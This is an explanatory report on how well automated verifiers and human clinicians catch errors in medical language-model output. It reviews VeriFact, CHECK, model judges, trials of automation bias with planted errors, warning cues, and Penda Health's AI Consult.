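VeriFact, a system from Stanford, compares each statement in a discharge summary with the notes in the patient's own record, since a guideline can't show whether the summary describes the right patient. It marks each one as supported, not supported or not addressed. In one example, a model wrote in a summary that doctors had put a man on a ventilator because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the ventilator was for a procedure, and VeriFact flagged the sentence.

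Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) tested their system, VeriFact, on 13,290 statements about 100 patients. Three clinicians also judged each statement, which took them 1,618 hours and shows why hospitals want to automate the work. For model-written summaries, VeriFact matched the clinicians' consensus on 92.7% of sentences, while individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7%. For single claims, the figures were 88.8% and 88.5%.

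Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact does this task better than the average clinician, but the comparison favours the software because VeriFact was scored against a consensus of three clinicians, while individual clinicians were scored against each other. A consensus varies less than one person's judgement, so an individual clinician would also tend to score higher against it than against a colleague. Most statements in the model-written summaries were also supported, so a verifier that approved everything would have had fairly high agreement.

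The clinicians disagreed most about possible errors. When at least one of them had marked a statement as not supported, their agreement was only 31% to 34%. If one of three raters objects and the other two don't, only one of the three pairs agrees, so these figures suggest that often only one clinician objected. This makes it hard to establish how many errors VeriFact should have found. Approved researchers can use the labelled statements in PhysioNet's *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026) to test newer verifiers.

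VeriFact treats the record as true, so it would accept a note that repeated the London patient's false diabetes entry. Correcting the entry might not help, because VeriFact can still retrieve the old document. It can also fail to confirm a true statement when a doctor adds something from the bedside that isn't in the record yet. On summaries written by doctors, who knew things that the available notes didn't contain, VeriFact agreed with the consensus on only 79.2% of single claims, even with the two negative verdicts merged.

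CHECK, from the Moffitt Cancer Center in Florida, combines a database with a statistical classifier. The database holds summaries of about 68,000 clinical trials. A language model judges whether the database implies the answer, and separately whether it implies the opposite. The classifier doesn't use the database. It compares the token probabilities that five models give to the same answer, on the theory that models agree more about facts than about inventions. CHECK then combines the two verdicts:

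| Database | Classifier | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | Fact | CHECK accepts the answer |
| Hallucination | Hallucination | CHECK flags the answer |
| Hallucination | Fact | An expert decides; the models may all have learned the same falsehood |
| Fact | Hallucination | An expert decides; the reasoning may be faulty |
| Not covered | Either | The classifier gives a provisional verdict, and an expert confirms it |

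The third row addresses a weakness of uncertainty-based detectors, which miss errors that models make confidently. The ESC pipeline has no such step, and a claim it can't verify passes.

Garcia-Fernandez, Felipe and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy AI for Medicine*, report that CHECK reduced hallucinations from 31% to 0.3%. The 31% is the rate for a Llama model that answered questions about trials when it had only their titles, and the 0.3% is the rate for the same model when it also had the database summaries. The raw trial records alone lowered the rate to 3.6%. The drop to 0.3% therefore shows the value of giving a model the right document, but it is little evidence of how well CHECK detects errors.

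The classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 but caught only 66% of the hallucinations in its main test. Its training data may also have made the task too easy, because the factual examples came mostly from answers written with a summary and the hallucinations mostly from answers written with only a title. The classifier could have learned to tell those two kinds of answer apart. On single claims, its AUROC was 0.90 for trials and 0.76 for descriptions of diseases.

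The amount of work CHECK leaves for experts depends on what its database covers. The database didn't cover 29% of the answers written from titles alone, compared with 2% of those written from summaries. The researchers reviewed 20 uncovered answers, the ten the classifier rated most likely to be false and the ten it rated least likely, and agreed with the classifier on 19. They did not review the answers in between, where the classifier is least certain.

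### When the judge shares the writer's errors

In several of these systems, the model that wrote the answer also judges it:

| Study | Writer | Judge | Source for the check | Human check of the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masimov and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | GPT-4.1-mini | Guidelines | Audit of all 606 flags, blind review of 100 accepted claims |
| Vladika and colleagues | GPT-4o | GPT-4o | Guidelines | Medical raters, 215 questions |
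| Chung and colleagues | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 70B | Patient's record | Three clinicians per statement |
| Garcia-Fernandez and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 70B | Trial summaries | Three scientists, a subset |
| Nasarian and colleagues | GPT-4o-mini | Llama 3.1 8B | None | None |

A model that has learned a wrong threshold may write that number and then, when checking its answer, misread the passage that contradicts it. The source may not be independent either. In CHECK, Llama models wrote the trial summaries, answered from them and judged the answers against them, so a mistake in a summary could be repeated in an answer and judged correct.

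Results can also become circular. Nasarian and colleagues report that 98.7% to 99.8% of CareGuardAI's answers were safe and reliable, but these rates come from the same two judges that decide which answers to release. Because the system gives its writer safety instructions and rejects answers the judges score poorly, high marks from those judges are almost guaranteed. No clinician reviewed the answers, and the hallucination judge was far from perfect, with an AUROC of 0.77 on a set of 200 answers.

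A second judge catches only some of the verifier's mistakes. Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 judge the 606 flagged claims again, using the same passages. It confirmed 234 of the 284 true hallucinations but repeated 113 of the verifier's 235 mistakes. Flagging only the claims that both models refuted would have raised precision from 47% to 61% but lost 18% of the true hallucinations. GPT-5.4 had also written the answers, so it wasn't an independent judge.

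Using models from different companies may reduce shared errors. *PanCanBench* (2026), a test of answers about pancreatic cancer, counts a claim as wrong only if both GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label it wrong after searching the web. If each judge wrongly flagged 10% of correct claims, and their mistakes were independent, both would flag only 1%. If half of one judge's mistakes recurred in the other, roughly as in the ESC study, both would flag 5%. The rule also misses any error that either judge fails to flag.

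Disagreement between judges may be more useful than agreement for deciding which claims a person should check first. In the internist's blind review, three of the 11 accepted claims that GPT-5.4 had disputed were wrong, compared with two of the other 89, though these numbers are small.

The best result for a model judge comes from the Mayo Clinic, where a virtual assistant answers patients' questions about their operations. In *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge*, Collaco, Wood and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge 1,285 answers that the same model had given 112 patients. Physicians considered 357 of the answers wrong or inappropriate. The judge caught 322 of these (90%) and also flagged 50 of the 928 good answers. Of the answers it passed, 3.8% were wrong or inappropriate.

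This is far better than the ESC verifier's performance, even though the writer and the judge were the same model. The judge had detailed rules, worked examples and approved patient information to compare the answers with. The task may also have been easier, because an answer counted as wrong if the assistant had failed to find any information or had sent a patient to the emergency department unnecessarily, and both are easier to spot than a number changed from 170 to 175.

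Success on one task doesn't carry over to others. Collaco and colleagues cite a 2026 study of answers to community health workers in which the best model judge matched clinicians on only four of 11 criteria. Automated scores can also produce odd rankings. In the oncology study, GPT-4o scored the AMEGA answers and, before any correction, gave Gemini 3.1 Pro 16.0 points and the tiny Llama 3.2 3B 20.2. Vladika and colleagues think prompts tuned for GPT models may explain Gemini's low scores. Whatever the cause, choosing a medical model based on such scores would be rash.

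### What a claim check leaves out

A fact-checking pipeline may skip the sentence a doctor most wants to check. In the ESC study, GPT-4.1-mini labelled some claims as specific to the patient, and the pipeline automatically marked these as unverifiable and let them pass. A claim such as "This patient should have valve surgery now" could go through unchecked even if every guideline fact around it had been verified. The oncology pipeline also used the question as a source, so it could catch a wrong age or test result. But the question and the guideline may not show whether a frail patient would survive the operation or want it.

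Splitting an answer into claims can also lose the connections between facts. One summary in the VeriFact study listed several tests and then several conditions they had ruled out. The model turned this into a claim that an ultrasound of the heart had found no infection around the eye, which such a scan can't show.

Guidelines leave some questions unanswered and may cover only part of a problem. If the verifier flags a claim just because the guideline doesn't mention it, the answer can lose correct information. This happened in the ESC study, where the verifier refuted 18 distinct claims that another source supported, and rewriting weakened 11 of them.

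A pipeline that starts from the claims in an answer also misses omissions, such as a missing warning, because there is no claim to check. If it started from the source instead, someone would first have to decide which points are important for that patient. The Mayo Clinic's judge looked for missing information, and it differed from the physicians most often on this point. In 25 of the 50 good answers that it flagged, the main reason was that the answer was incomplete or not specific enough.

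## How well do clinicians and patients catch a model's errors?

Detectors and claim checks usually pass doubtful cases to a person, and in hospitals without such software, human review is the only check. Researchers have tested how well people catch errors by showing them a model's wrong answers and counting how many they accepted. Clinicians missed most of the errors in several of these experiments, though the results depend heavily on the task and on how the researchers counted misses.

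### Two ways to miss an error

People with automation bias accept a machine's suggestions too readily and discount information that contradicts them, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). The strength of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable for the result.

A doctor may doubt a wrong dose in a drafted letter but accept it, thinking the software is probably right, or may sign the letter without checking the dose. AHRQ, the US government's agency for research on healthcare quality, calls poor monitoring of a machine "automation complacency". This complacency tends to get worse as the machine gets more reliable, because people who rarely find errors stop looking for them.

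Psychologists distinguish commission errors, in which someone acts on wrong advice, from omission errors, in which someone overlooks a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) uses both terms. If a model leaves out an urgent referral, it can cause an omission error even when the doctor reads every word of its answer.

Experiments mostly measure how often people defer to wrong advice. Participants know that judging the advice is their task, so they have more reason to check it than a doctor at the end of a long shift. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how often clinicians skip the check in normal work.

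The clearest evidence of automation bias is a doctor abandoning a right answer after seeing wrong advice. A wrong final answer alone doesn't prove it, because the doctor might have got the case wrong without the advice. To tell the two apart, researchers have to record the doctor's answer before showing the advice.

### Planted errors in ChatGPT's advice

A randomised trial in Pakistan, published in *NEJM AI* in April 2026, tested whether doctors would catch errors in a language model's recommendations. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, which should have made them hard to mislead. According to the trial's preprint, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could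 consult GPT-4o's recommendations, conventional reference material, or both. Half of the doctors got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored each doctor's answers without knowing the doctor's group. The scores covered the diagnoses considered, the evidence for and against each one, and the proposed next steps. The average score was 84.9% with error-free advice and 73.3% with flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14.0 percentage points. Doctors with error-free advice put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for doctors with flawed advice.

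These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because the flawed group saw errors in only three of its six cases. If the two groups did equally well on the unaltered cases, the flawed group scored about 62% on the three with errors, 23 points below the control group. The averages also include doctors who didn't use the advice. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. If the errors affected only those participants, their scores on the three cases fell by about 33 points.

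But part of that gap may come from the correct advice that the control group received. The trial had no group that worked without ChatGPT, so we can't tell how the doctors would have done alone. If they would have scored 75% on the three altered cases, then wrong advice lowered scores by about 13 points, and correct advice raised the control group's scores by the other 10.

The trial shows that wrong advice still misled doctors who had been trained to evaluate a model's output. Ashoo writes that the training made no difference to automation bias, but the trial can't show that because every participant had the training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial of prompts meant to make doctors more careful.

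### Doctors who answered first

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied 46 doctors working in dermatology in 21 countries. All but three had finished their specialist training, and 20 had at least ten years' experience since then. The doctors answered each of 16 multiple-choice questions on their own, then saw the answer and sources given by CORA, a retrieval system built on the open model Llama-4 Scout. They judged whether each source supported CORA's answer and could then change their own. The researchers did not plant any of CORA's errors.

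With CORA's help, the doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The published counts give this breakdown of the 736 decisions:

| Doctor's first answer | CORA's answer | Decisions | Doctor right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Right | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In the second row, doctors who received wrong advice kept 64.6% of their 48 right answers. Chanda and colleagues conclude that the doctors were distinguishing good advice from bad, since people with strong automation bias would have given up nearly all 48.

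However, the doctors did much worse than 64.6% when CORA was wrong. They ended up with the right answer in only 31 of those 92 decisions, or 34%. In 44 of the 92, the doctor had also been wrong at first, and none of those doctors reached the right answer. This matters because doctors often consult a model about things they don't know.

The table also shows that doctors sometimes trusted CORA too little. CORA was right in 644 decisions (87.5%), so doctors would have been more accurate if they had always accepted its answer than they actually were (82.6%). They rejected right advice and stayed wrong in 61 decisions, compared with 17 in which they gave up a right answer after seeing wrong advice. Telling doctors to be more sceptical could therefore lower their overall accuracy, even if they caught more of the model's errors.

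Citations seemed to make wrong advice much more persuasive. Doctors kept their own right answer in 8 of 23 cases when they thought at least one source supported CORA's wrong answer, and in 23 of 25 when they thought none did. They also adopted right advice more often with a supporting source (76.9% of cases) than without one (34.0%).

These comparisons don't prove that the citations changed the doctors' minds, because Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive sources at random. A doctor who already found CORA's answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, despite instructions to judge the two separately. But retrieval systems encourage doctors to use citations to decide whether to trust an answer, and in this study that check often failed when the answer was wrong.

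### Asking people to find the hallucinations

A September 2026 study in *npj Digital Medicine* tested whether junior clinicians could find hallucinations in medical information from GPT-4o during simulated encounters. They detected 15.8% of the hallucinations, according to Ashoo, and 13% of the clinicians found none. They did no better when the clinical stakes were higher.

Bad luck could partly explain why 13% of clinicians found no hallucinations. If each clinician had faced 12, with an independent 15.8% chance of noticing each, about 13% would have found none. It is more worrying that clinicians did no better when a mistake could kill the patient, because people who miss errors for lack of effort should do better in those cases. The clinicians may have lacked the knowledge to recognise the errors, or they may not have adjusted their effort to the risk.

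Reviewers with a sensitivity of 15.8% would miss most of the errors in a drafted note. Asgari and colleagues found about 19 major hallucinations per 100 notes in their tests of GPT-4, and these reviewers would catch about three of them. A doctor who has just held the consultation should do better, but AHRQ warns that scribes may weaken this advantage, because people remember information better when they produce it themselves than when they only read it.

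Sensitivity is also only half of the picture, because a reviewer can catch more errors simply by doubting everything. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating AI into clinical education*, used a measure that takes false alarms into account. They gave answers from GPT-4o to 137 trainee general practitioners in China, with an average age of 26, about a third of whom had never used AI. The trainees detected hallucinations with an average accuracy of 55.0%. Their average d′ (pronounced "d prime") was 0.39, where

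d′ = z(sensitivity) − z(false-positive rate),

and z converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a normal distribution. A d′ of 0 means that a reviewer flags right and wrong answers equally often. A reviewer with a d′ of 0.39 and no leaning towards either verdict would flag about 58% of the wrong answers and 42% of the right ones. Under the usual assumptions for this measure, that corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.61, which is close to the weak token-probability detectors in the endoscopy comparison.

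Review at this level can make a good model's answers less accurate. GPT-4o answered 80.8% of the questions correctly, and accuracy fell to 80.1% after the trainees reviewed its answers. On questions about professional practice, accuracy fell from 57.0% to 44.2%. The trainees must have rejected more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. About one in five of the model's answers was wrong, so at the rates above, only a quarter of the flagged answers would be errors.

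Some of the hallucinations in this study were also unusually hard to spot. They included right answers with flawed explanations and wrong answers with correct explanations, so a trainee who checked only the correct part would have missed the error.

In a randomised trial of 111 novice medical students, misleading AI explanations lowered diagnostic accuracy (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*). Correct explanations gave no significant improvement over no explanation, though a trial this small could have missed a modest benefit. Students who saw misleading explanations were no more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, so asking them how sure they were wouldn't have helped a supervisor find the mistakes.

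### Draft replies to patients

A 2025 simulation by Biro and colleagues gave doctors a task closer to everyday office work than judging answers to medical questions. Twenty primary care doctors in the Baltimore–Washington area reviewed AI drafts of replies to 18 patient messages and edited them before "sending" them. Four of the drafts contained an error, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. One had a typo in a drug name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. The third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth mistook a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, for a stomach bug.

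In the PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 doctors missed, on average, two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. At least 13 doctors missed each error, and only one corrected all four. Only five noticed the problem with the reply in the child's case, which was probably the most dangerous of the four. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

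Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the faulty drafts without any edits. Since at least 65% missed each error, at least a fifth must have changed something else in the draft and left the error in. These doctors had clearly looked at the text, but some may have been improving the tone or wording without checking whether the medical advice was right. The doctors who changed nothing may have read the draft and agreed with it, or barely read it, and we can't tell which from the number of edits.

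Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 good drafts may have made the doctors less vigilant. If so, reviewers would catch an even smaller share of the errors as models improve, though patients could still be safer. Suppose that 220 of every 1,000 drafts contain an error, roughly the rate in the simulation, and doctors miss two thirds of them. About 147 faulty replies reach patients. If a better model makes errors in only 20 drafts and less vigilant doctors miss 90% of those, 18 faulty replies reach patients. The doctors' review is much less useful in the second case, but almost 90% fewer faulty replies get through.

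### Whether experience helps

Most of the participants who did badly at finding hallucinations were juniors, trainees or students, so senior doctors might do better. The best evidence on this comes mainly from studies of older kinds of AI that interpret images.

*Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 sets of mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Experience therefore helped mainly when the suggestion was wrong, but even very experienced radiologists got more than half of those cases wrong.

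Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. Those with more professional experience relied less on the AI. In about 7% of cases, an expert replaced an accurate estimate with an inaccurate one after seeing wrong advice. Time pressure didn't make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger.

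That 7% is much lower than the 35% of right answers that the dermatologists gave up when CORA was wrong, but much of the difference may come from the denominator. The dermatologists' 17 reversals are only 2.3% of all 736 decisions, because CORA was usually right and rarely had the chance to mislead them. A low overall rate can therefore hide a high rate of deference in the cases where review is needed.

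In *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support*, primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed ear infections from pictures of eardrums, with suggestions from a fictitious AI. The most experienced doctors benefited from correct suggestions and were not misled by wrong ones. However, the task was narrow and familiar to them, whereas a language model may give advice on a rare disease that even a senior doctor has never treated.

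People also follow wrong advice from other people. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which humans gave all the advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as AI advice. Inaccurate advice lowered accuracy whatever the label. Some of what researchers call automation bias may therefore be ordinary deference to any plausible suggestion, and telling readers that an AI wrote a draft may not be enough to make them doubt it.

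### Review in live care

Clinicians in real hospitals seem to use AI drafts more selectively than the simulations suggest. At a large health system in New York City, 75 health professionals used 19.4% of the AI-drafted replies to patients between October 2023 and August 2024, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that clinicians in other pilots also used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used.

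A clinician who discards a poor draft and writes a new reply avoids the draft's errors, even without noticing them. Discarding a draft is a less obvious choice in a simulation built around editing, so the pilots may show a protective habit that the experiments miss. But frequent editing is weak evidence of careful checking, since many of the doctors in the simulation by Biro and colleagues edited drafts and still left the errors in.

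Doctors seem to accept more of the AI's text when it saves them a long writing task. In a 2026 study of 384 hospital discharges, they used AI-generated text in 57% of the final summaries (epocrates, *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout*, 2026). The main concern was missing details, which are hard to notice by reading the summary alone.

Use and edit rates don't show how many errors remained in the messages and summaries that clinicians approved. To find out, other clinicians would have to recheck a sample against the patients' records without knowing what the first reviewer had changed. This would also provide evidence on how experienced specialists review current models' output during normal work, which is the scarcest kind of evidence at the moment. The trials with planted errors used GPT-4o or tools that weren't language models, and written cases leave out the patient,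 whose answers might contradict the tool's output.

### Patients without a clinician

Patients who ask a chatbot for advice at home have to judge the answer themselves. They also have to decide what to tell it. A trial in *Nature Medicine* in February 2026, led by the University of Oxford, tested both tasks together. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, from a common cold to bleeding on the brain. The researchers asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what might be wrong and what to do next. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R, and a control group used whatever they would normally use, such as an internet search. Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a Reuters report, gives these results:

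| | Identified a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| Models given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People who used a chatbot did no better than the control group, so the models' high score for identifying conditions was a very poor predictor of how much they would help the public.

The 34.5% doesn't measure how often people caught the model's errors, because a conversation could fail before the model made any mistake. In one case described in CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a participant reported severe stomach pain that had lasted an hour but left out details of its location and frequency that pointed to gallstones. The model suggested indigestion. About half of the mistakes seemed to come from what users had left out or failed to stress, though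 that share is uncertain because the researchers examined only about 30 conversations in detail.

The models' answers often mixed good and bad recommendations, and users struggled to tell them apart, according to the University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice*. Some errors were easy to notice, such as an emergency phone number with too few digits, but others were not. Two people described the same symptoms of bleeding on the brain, including a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who mentioned the "worst headache ever" was told to go to hospital, while the one who called the headache "terrible" was told to lie down in a dark room. Someone without medical training would have little reason to question the second answer.

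Better information from users would have solved only part of the problem, because the models gave the wrong course of action in almost 44% of cases even with the full scenario. Knowing whether to call an ambulance can matter more to a patient than knowing which disease they have.

The study also used invented illnesses. Someone with real pain could answer questions about it that the scenario didn't cover, but might be too frightened or ill to describe it clearly. OpenAI told The New York Times, whose report CNA Lifestyle republished, that it had phased out the model in the study and that current ChatGPT models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. Such a question might have brought out the missing details about the stomach pain. The Oxford team plans to repeat the study in other countries and languages, and over time, to see whether the results change.

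## When does human review help, and how can it catch more?

Researchers disagree about whether a clinician should have to approve everything consequential that a medical model writes. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, argue that review is essential because invented or missing facts are unacceptable in routine care. Colelough, Bartels and Demner-Fushman (2026), in *Quantifying Hallucinations in Large Language Models on Medical Textbooks*, also call expert oversight necessary and say it is the main cost of using these models. They had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write 5,543 questions and answers from textbook passages. Medically trained annotators gave 98.8% of them the top score for relevance to general practice but found hallucinations in 19.7%. The study's definition of a hallucination includes irrelevant answers,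 so the share of medical falsehoods was probably lower.

The argument against human review is that a reviewer can improve an answer only by knowing or noticing something the model didn't. If the model is more accurate than the reviewer, the reviewer may introduce more errors than they correct, and the patient also waits longer.

Some arithmetic shows when each side is right. Suppose that a share e of the model's answers is wrong, and that a reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong answers and spoils a share d of the right ones. Review raises accuracy only if

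c·e > d·(1 − e).

If 20% of a model's answers are wrong, review reduces errors only when the share of wrong answers the reviewer corrects (c) is more than four times the share of right answers the reviewer changes to wrong ones (d). If 2% are wrong, c has to be more than 49 times d. A reviewer who improved the results of an older model could therefore worsen those of a newer, more accurate one.

The dermatology doctors who used CORA, described in the previous section, fell short of this standard. They ended up right in 34% of the decisions where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 10% of those where it was right. With CORA's error rate of 12.5%, c needed to be seven times d, and it was only about three times. (These doctors had answered before they saw CORA's advice, which isn't quite the same as reviewing it.)

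The formula counts every error equally, but a hospital might reasonably accept slightly lower accuracy if its reviewers caught the few errors that could kill someone.

### Model alone, clinician alone, or both

An early trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, made many people doubt that adding a doctor to a model always helps. In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half could use GPT-4 in addition to their usual references. Their median score was 76%, compared with 74% for the others, and the adjusted difference of 2 percentage points could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 on its own scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who worked without it.

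That last comparison was exploratory, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2 to 30 points. The trial also didn't test review itself, because the doctors could consult or ignore the model and never had to approve its answer. The trial is now mainly of historical interest, but it showed that access to a higher-scoring model doesn't automatically raise a doctor's score.

Takayama and colleagues tested review directly at Kyoto University Hospital in early 2025. Eight eye doctors edited drafts by Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, a small, fast model, while nine others wrote the same documents from scratch using matching templates. Both groups worked from six simulated patient records. Specialists then rated the overall quality of each document from 0 to 10:

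| | Model alone | Doctor alone | Doctor editing the draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 6.0 | 6.9 | 7.8 |
| Discharge referral letters | 5.3 | 6.8 | 8.0 |

The edited drafts were rated highest for both kinds of document, but in the main analysis their lead over the doctors' own writing was statistically significant only for the referral letters. The ratings are also less reliable than they look, because only one specialist graded each document and the blinding was weak. Graders correctly guessed the origin of 76% of the summaries that doctors had written alone. The hospital's eye department had also helped to develop the software.

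Review did much less for AMIE, a Google system that interviews patients by text. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a "guardrailed" version built on Gemini 2.0 Flash. It takes the patient's history but may not give patients a diagnosis or personal advice, and a second model checks every reply for either before the patient sees it. AMIE then writes a structured note with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient. A primary care doctor reads both alongside the transcript, edits them, and either approves the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

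Actors played the patients in 60 scenarios. According to an automated grader, AMIE's first-choice diagnosis was right in 81.7% of them, compared with 63.3% for nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 53.3% for early-career doctors. These clinicians worked under the same ban on giving advice as AMIE, which was unfamiliar to them, so the comparison probably understates their ability. When the supervising doctors edited AMIE's notes, independent raters judged that the diagnoses got better in four scenarios and worse in 13.

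The supervisors' edits improved the diagnoses more often when a person wrote the first draft than when AMIE did. They helped in 12 scenarios for the early-career doctors and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. This fits the formula, since a weaker draft leaves more to correct. Although their changes to AMIE's diagnoses rarely helped, the supervisors could consistently correct facts that it had made up or got wrong.

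The Kyoto and AMIE simulations tentatively suggest that review works best when the reviewer can compare the text with a record or transcript, and worst when they have to replace the model's judgement with their own. Some of AMIE's apparent losses may also reflect different standards, because the supervisors sometimes considered billing or later care when editing, and the raters may not have considered either. In interviews, supervisors said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient directly, which might have given them information that AMIE lacked.

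### A traffic light beside the answer

If reviewers can't examine everything equally closely, a warning could show them where to look. In a randomised trial from June 2026, Qazi and colleagues gave 72 doctors with AI training six written cases, along with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1 that they could choose to open. Three recommendations contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests and, for each case, a percentage rating with a coloured light. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

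If the whole gain came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. In the earlier Pakistani trial of planted errors, flawed advice lowered scores by 14 points across all six cases. The cue might therefore recover about half of such a loss, although the two trials used different models. The later trial can't separate the effects of the accuracy figure and the coloured light, because the same doctors saw both.

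The rating was the average confidence of three models. According to Qazi and colleagues' registered plan, these were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, so one of the raters had also written the advice. The light was red if the average fell below ChatGPT's test accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only if all three models were 100% confident.

### When the light is wrong

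A cue can fail by marking wrong advice as safe or by casting doubt on right advice. The plan's strict rule for green should make false reassurance rare, but it probably also gives a lot of sound advice an orange light, from which the doctor learns very little. Averaging the models' ratings can also hide a useful disagreement. If two models rate a recommendation at 100% and the third at 70%, the average is 90%. If the test accuracy were 88%, for example, the light would be orange despite the third model's much lower rating. Showing the lowest rating would reveal the disagreement but cause more false alarms.

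The planted errors may have made the raters' task too easy. The researchers chose these errors, so GPT-5.1 was judging mistakes it hadn't made. In real use it would have to rate its own mistakes, which models often repeat with confidence. The other two models might share the same false belief, and the light could then be green for the advice that most needs checking.

The effect of a wrong light depends on how much doctors rely on it. In an invented example, a doctor catches half of all errors without the light. With it, the doctor catches 75% of the errors marked red but relaxes and catches only 20% of the others. If the light marks 80 of 100 errors red, the doctor catches 60 of those and 4 of the others, or 64 in total. If it marks only 40, the doctor catches 30 and 12, or 42 in total, which is fewer than the 50 caught without the light. The light has to mark about 55% of errors red for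 the doctor to catch as many as without it.

Doctors may have taken CORA's citations as a sign that its answers were safe to accept, since they gave up right answers more often when they thought a source supported CORA's wrong one. A trial of warning cues would therefore need to include some cases where the cue is deliberately wrong and report those separately. An average over all cases could hide harm in the few where the cue misleads.

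### A model that reviews the clinician

AI Consult, a tool from the Kenyan clinic chain Penda Health, uses a model to review the clinician's work, rather than the other way around. The clinician sees the patient and makes the decisions, while GPT-4o reads the notes in the background. A green tick means GPT-4o flagged no problems, and a yellow bell marks advice that the clinician can open or ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but can still keep the original decision.

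In one visit described in WEMU's *This AI tool promises a 'second sight of eyes' to clinicians* (2026), a clinical officer thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose just had a cold. A yellow alert about his fast heart rate prompted her to check his heart, and she heard a whoosh through her stethoscope. A specialist confirmed a congenital heart defect.

This arrangement has an advantage over reviewing a draft. If the model misses a problem, the clinician's own decision still stands, whereas a mistake in a draft goes into the record unless someone removes it. Clinicians may still start to treat the green tick as proof that their plan is right. Nolan and Burke (2026), in *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, also suggest that models may be better suited to checking notes that doctors have written. They transcribed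 12 simulated consultations with Google's NotebookLM and found an average of 19 errors per consultation that changed the meaning of a word or phrase.

Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without AI Consult. Doctors who graded a sample of the notes found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. That is one fewer visit with a diagnostic error for every 18 visits, and one fewer with a treatment error for every 14. But the graders saw only the written notes, so some of the improvement may be better record-keeping. OpenAI paid for the study, and several of its staff co-wrote the paper.

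Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues' 2025 randomised trial, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, followed about 9,700 patients of 103 clinical officers. Experts again preferred the AI group's diagnoses and treatment plans. Treatment failure within 14 days, the main outcome, occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of treatment failure were 23% lower with AI Consult, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher.

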